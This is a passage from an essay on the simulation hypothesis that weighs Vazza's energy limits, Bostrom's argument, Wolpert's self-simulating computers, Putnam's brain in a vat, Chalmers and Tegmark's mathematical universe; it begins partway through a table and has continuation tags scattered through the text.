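| The Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 3 × 10⁵² |
| The Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4 × 10²⁸ |

The visible universe contains only about 3 × 10⁷¹ joules, so a universe like ours could not store a full copy of itself. Storing the Earth in full detail would take about as much energy as a cluster of several hundred thousand stars would release if all its mass were converted to energy. Storing a lower-resolution Earth, detailed enough to include the most energetic neutrinos yet detected, which can pass through the planet, would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes.

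Running the low-resolution Earth is harder than storing it. To follow those neutrinos, the computer has to take about 2.4 × 10³¹ steps for each simulated second. Vazza considers the fastest computer that physics seems to allow, a black hole about three nanometres across. By his figures it would need between 4.2 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds to simulate one second. This is between 1.3 million and 95 million years. (He converts the lower figure to 14 million years, which is ten times too many.)

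People in the simulation would not notice times like these, which Vazza calls absurdly long, because their clocks and thoughts would slow down together. The energy required is a stronger objection. If every step erases every bit, each simulated second uses about 10⁶⁰ joules even at 2.7 kelvin, roughly the energy in the mass of four galaxies like ours. But this energy goes into erasing bits, and computers can in principle work without erasing any. He acknowledges this but says that correcting errors always requires some erasing.

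Vazza also assumes that the simulators would compute far more than anyone observes. He uses the most information the Earth could hold before it became a black hole, rather than the amount it does hold. Bostrom's simulators need only give people convincing experiences. *Simulation Inferences* reports his estimate that 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations would be enough to simulate a world. Vazza's low-resolution Earth takes about 4 × 10⁸² operations for a single second, even with just one operation per bit at each step. Bostrom's figure is lower because his simulators only have to put the right number on a screen when a physicist looks at it, without following a neutrino through the Earth. *Astrophysical Constraints … from a Biological Point of View*, a preprint that answers Vazza, similarly suggests that a simulation which responds to events and observers would need much less computing.

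Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. In *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an article about their commentary, they accept that a universe like ours could not simulate a similar universe, but say that Vazza has not addressed Bostrom's basic premise. Vazza said in a Mastodon post in April 2026 that he stood by his result.

The simulating world might also have different physics. Vazza explored this possibility by generating a million imaginary universes on a computer. In each, he varied six constants at random over a range of 40 powers of ten, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity. In some of them, a computer could run the low-resolution Earth in real time with modest power. He kept the form of the laws the same, but the simulators' laws could also take a different form. He compares us to conscious characters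 in Pac-Man, who could never work out from their maze that the world outside has gravity and a third dimension.

This reply protects the simulation hypothesis from Vazza's figures, but it weakens Bostrom's argument for the hypothesis. Bostrom argues from what our own descendants could do with computers that obey our laws of physics. If the simulators live under unknown laws, we have no similar basis for estimating how many simulations they run. A better reply for someone who wants to keep Bostrom's argument is that simulators would take shortcuts.

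### A universe that simulates itself

The simulating computer might be in our own universe. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) notes that simulating a universe involves no contradiction if the simulation leaves out the computer that runs it. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that the simulation can also include the computer, even though the computer would then have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on without end.

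Wolpert assumes that a program can calculate how the universe changes, and that the universe contains a universal computer whose memory can grow as much as necessary. He proves that for any time t, there is a program that makes this computer eventually output the state of the whole universe at t. That output includes the computer's own state at t, while it was working on the prediction.

The proof uses a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, which implies that a program can work with a complete copy of its own text. Programmers often demonstrate this by writing short programs that print themselves. A program with its own text and the laws of its universe can calculate what it will be doing at time t without starting from an infinite series of nested computers.

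A computer that simulates the universe containing it can output the universe's complete state at time t only after t. Suppose the computer's memory at time t holds 10 bits and the state of the rest of the universe takes 3. The complete state then takes 13 bits, which is too many for the memory at time t. The memory can hold all 13 only later, if it has grown.

If a computer in our universe simulated the whole universe, there would be a version of you outside the computer and another inside it, with the same history and records. Wolpert concludes that no experiment could tell you which one you were, and that both would be you. The question "Am I simulated?" might then have no single answer. Tegmark doubts that our universe has enough storage or time for universal computation, so the result may not apply to it.

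Wolpert also criticises attempts to calculate the probability that we are simulated. He studies infinitely many computable universes, which, like Tegmark's structures, can't all have equal weight. Bostrom's simple fraction avoids this problem only if he counts a finite number of people.

### Brains in vats and worlds made of bits

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam argued that certain hypotheses of this kind can't be true if we can state them. He imagined that everyone has always been a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that supplies all their experiences. His argument depends on how words get their meanings. If an ant happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand, it hasn't drawn Churchill, because it has no connection with him. In the same way, Putnam thought, nobody can talk about vats without some causal connection to them.

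1. A word refers to a kind of thing only if the speaker has the right causal connection to things of that kind.
2. A brain that has always been in a vat has no such connection to real vats, only to the images of vats that the computer produces.
3. So when such a brain says "I am a brain in a vat", it means that it is a brain in one of the vats in the image.
4. It is not in one of those vats, so what it says is false.

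Therefore nobody who has always been a brain in a vat can truly say so.

People outside vats can't truly say "I am a brain in a vat" either, so the sentence is false whoever says it. But the argument doesn't work for someone whose brain was put in a vat last week, because her words still have their old meanings. The argument is also less reassuring than it seems. You know that "I am not a brain in a vat" is true when you say it, but unless you know whether your word "vat" refers to vats or to images, you don't know which fact makes it true.

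The argument is even weaker against simulations. If every computer we have seen is simulated, those computers still add numbers and run programs. "Computer" means anything organised in the right way, so the word can apply to a machine outside our world too. Chalmers has made this reply to Putnam. It also makes sense to ask whether our world depends on something else, as the world of a video game depends on a console, even if we have never seen what it depends on.

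Chalmers thinks that if we are simulated, most of our ordinary beliefs are still true. Tables and trees would still exist, and learning that they are made of bits would be much like learning that they are made of atoms. BBC Science Focus' *Your reality really could be a simulation, say experts. Here’s why* explains that he thinks this because the computer's circuits and data are real. The article adds that most of us feel physical existence is a different level of reality.

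Chalmers can answer that physics has only ever described how things such as electrons behave and relate to one another, so patterns in a computer with the same relations have everything that physics attributes to electrons. *Universe creation on a computer* rejects this, arguing that a digital simulation does not bring the simulated system into existence, so no one could live in one. The dispute is over whether simulated people exist. Many people find it obvious that a simulated storm isn't real because it doesn't make anyone wet, but it would make simulated people wet if there were any.

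Chalmers's view has much in common with the identity claim, because on both views the right structure is enough for a table to exist. But in an ordinary simulation the bits are states of a machine, which may itself be made of something more than structure, whereas Tegmark's view requires no machine underneath the structure.

### What finding the computer would tell us

In 2006 the physicists Stephen Hsu and Anthony Zee suggested that a creator of our universe could have left a message in the cosmic microwave background, where every civilisation could read it. If astronomers found a long message there, with instructions for an experiment that nobody had thought of and a correct prediction of its result, the probability of this happening by chance would be tiny. The likelihood ratio would therefore strongly favour the hypothesis that somebody wrote the message. A few more such messages might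 convince almost everyone that our universe was running on a computer.

The discovery would refute the claim that the world we see is all there is, but not the claim that reality is a mathematical structure. Tegmark could say that our universe and the computer are parts of one larger structure. Butterfield could say that the computer has mass and charge, which no pure structure has. Both would expect the same messages, because they accept the same account of how the computer works.

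The simulators could not help us, because they would have to use instruments and records inside their own world to work out whether it was just a structure, as we do in ours. Their complete physics would include every result they could obtain, and the argument from equal likelihoods would apply to them. If they found that they were simulated too, the same question would arise about the next world.

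We would learn something about the nature of physical quantities, though. Charge in our world might turn out to be a pattern of voltages in the simulators' world. This would support Russell's view that physics describes the structure of things and not their nature, since we would have measured charge for centuries without suspecting what it was. But we would then have to ask whether voltage in their world was anything more than its relations to other quantities.

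### A simulation that nobody runs

Tegmark's memory stick holds a description of a universe, but no computer runs it. To see whether the people in the description would notice the difference, we can start with an ordinary simulation and change it one step at a time. At noon in the simulated world, a woman looks at her watch and remembers looking at it a minute earlier.

First suppose that the programmers pause the computer for a year between 11:59 and noon. The woman doesn't notice, just as the characters in a film wouldn't notice if the projector stopped between two frames. Next suppose that the computer calculates her whole history and saves every moment of it. If the programmers later read the moments out one by one, she looks at her watch at noon and remembers 11:59. The data are the same if nobody reads them, so they still include a moment when her watch shows noon and her brain contains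 a record of the minute before.

Finally, the programmers delete the history and keep only the laws and the starting state. Tegmark expects that a short program could specify our universe in this way. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a five-cell pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. The rules and a drawing of the glider therefore determine that it will be a million cells away after four million steps, even though nobody has worked out the steps between. The laws and the starting state likewise determine what the woman's watch shows at noon, although nothing on the stick corresponds to her or her watch.

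None of these changes affects anything she could write down, say or remember. If she kept a diary to check whether anyone was running her world, every entry would be the same in all versions. So if there are people in the unread description, they notice no difference.

But perhaps an unread description contains no people. Chalmers, like Kanai and Ma, thinks that a computation needs physical states that cause one another, which a running computer has and a memory stick in a drawer lacks. On their view, simulated people stop existing when the machine stops. You could then rule out being a character in an unread description, as long as your experience itself counts as evidence and not just your reports of it. This is the same private test as in the headache example, and it leads to the same dispute.

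Tegmark thinks instead that the universe described on the stick exists whether or not the stick does. He adds that some universes described this way might contain an identical stick. If sticks could make universes real, such a stick would support its own existence.

Another reason to doubt that the stick matters is that its bits would describe a different universe if we read them with a different code. Wolpert considers a related case, in which the simulators run our universe in encrypted form and then lose the key. The computer would keep running, but no one outside could tell that it contained a universe. If any code were allowed, almost any object could count as a description of almost anything, as in Egan's dust theory. It would then be hard to say which universe a stick could make real.

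This supports Tegmark's claim that the stick does nothing, but not his claim that the universe it describes exists anyway. A recipe doesn't produce a cake, and we don't usually conclude from this that the cake must exist anyway. Tegmark would answer that a recipe leaves out almost everything about a cake, whereas the stick specifies every relation in the universe. This answer succeeds only if a universe consists entirely of relations, which is what he set out to show.

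Tegmark's view also changes Bostrom's calculation. If every mathematical structure exists, so does every possible simulated person, even if no civilisation ever builds a computer. The number of simulations that people run then matters only if running one gives its inhabitants more weight in the calculation. Tegmark asks whether running a simulation makes the simulated universe exist "more", and leaves the question open. If it doesn't, our descendants could run a billion simulations of their ancestors without making it any more likely that we are simulated.
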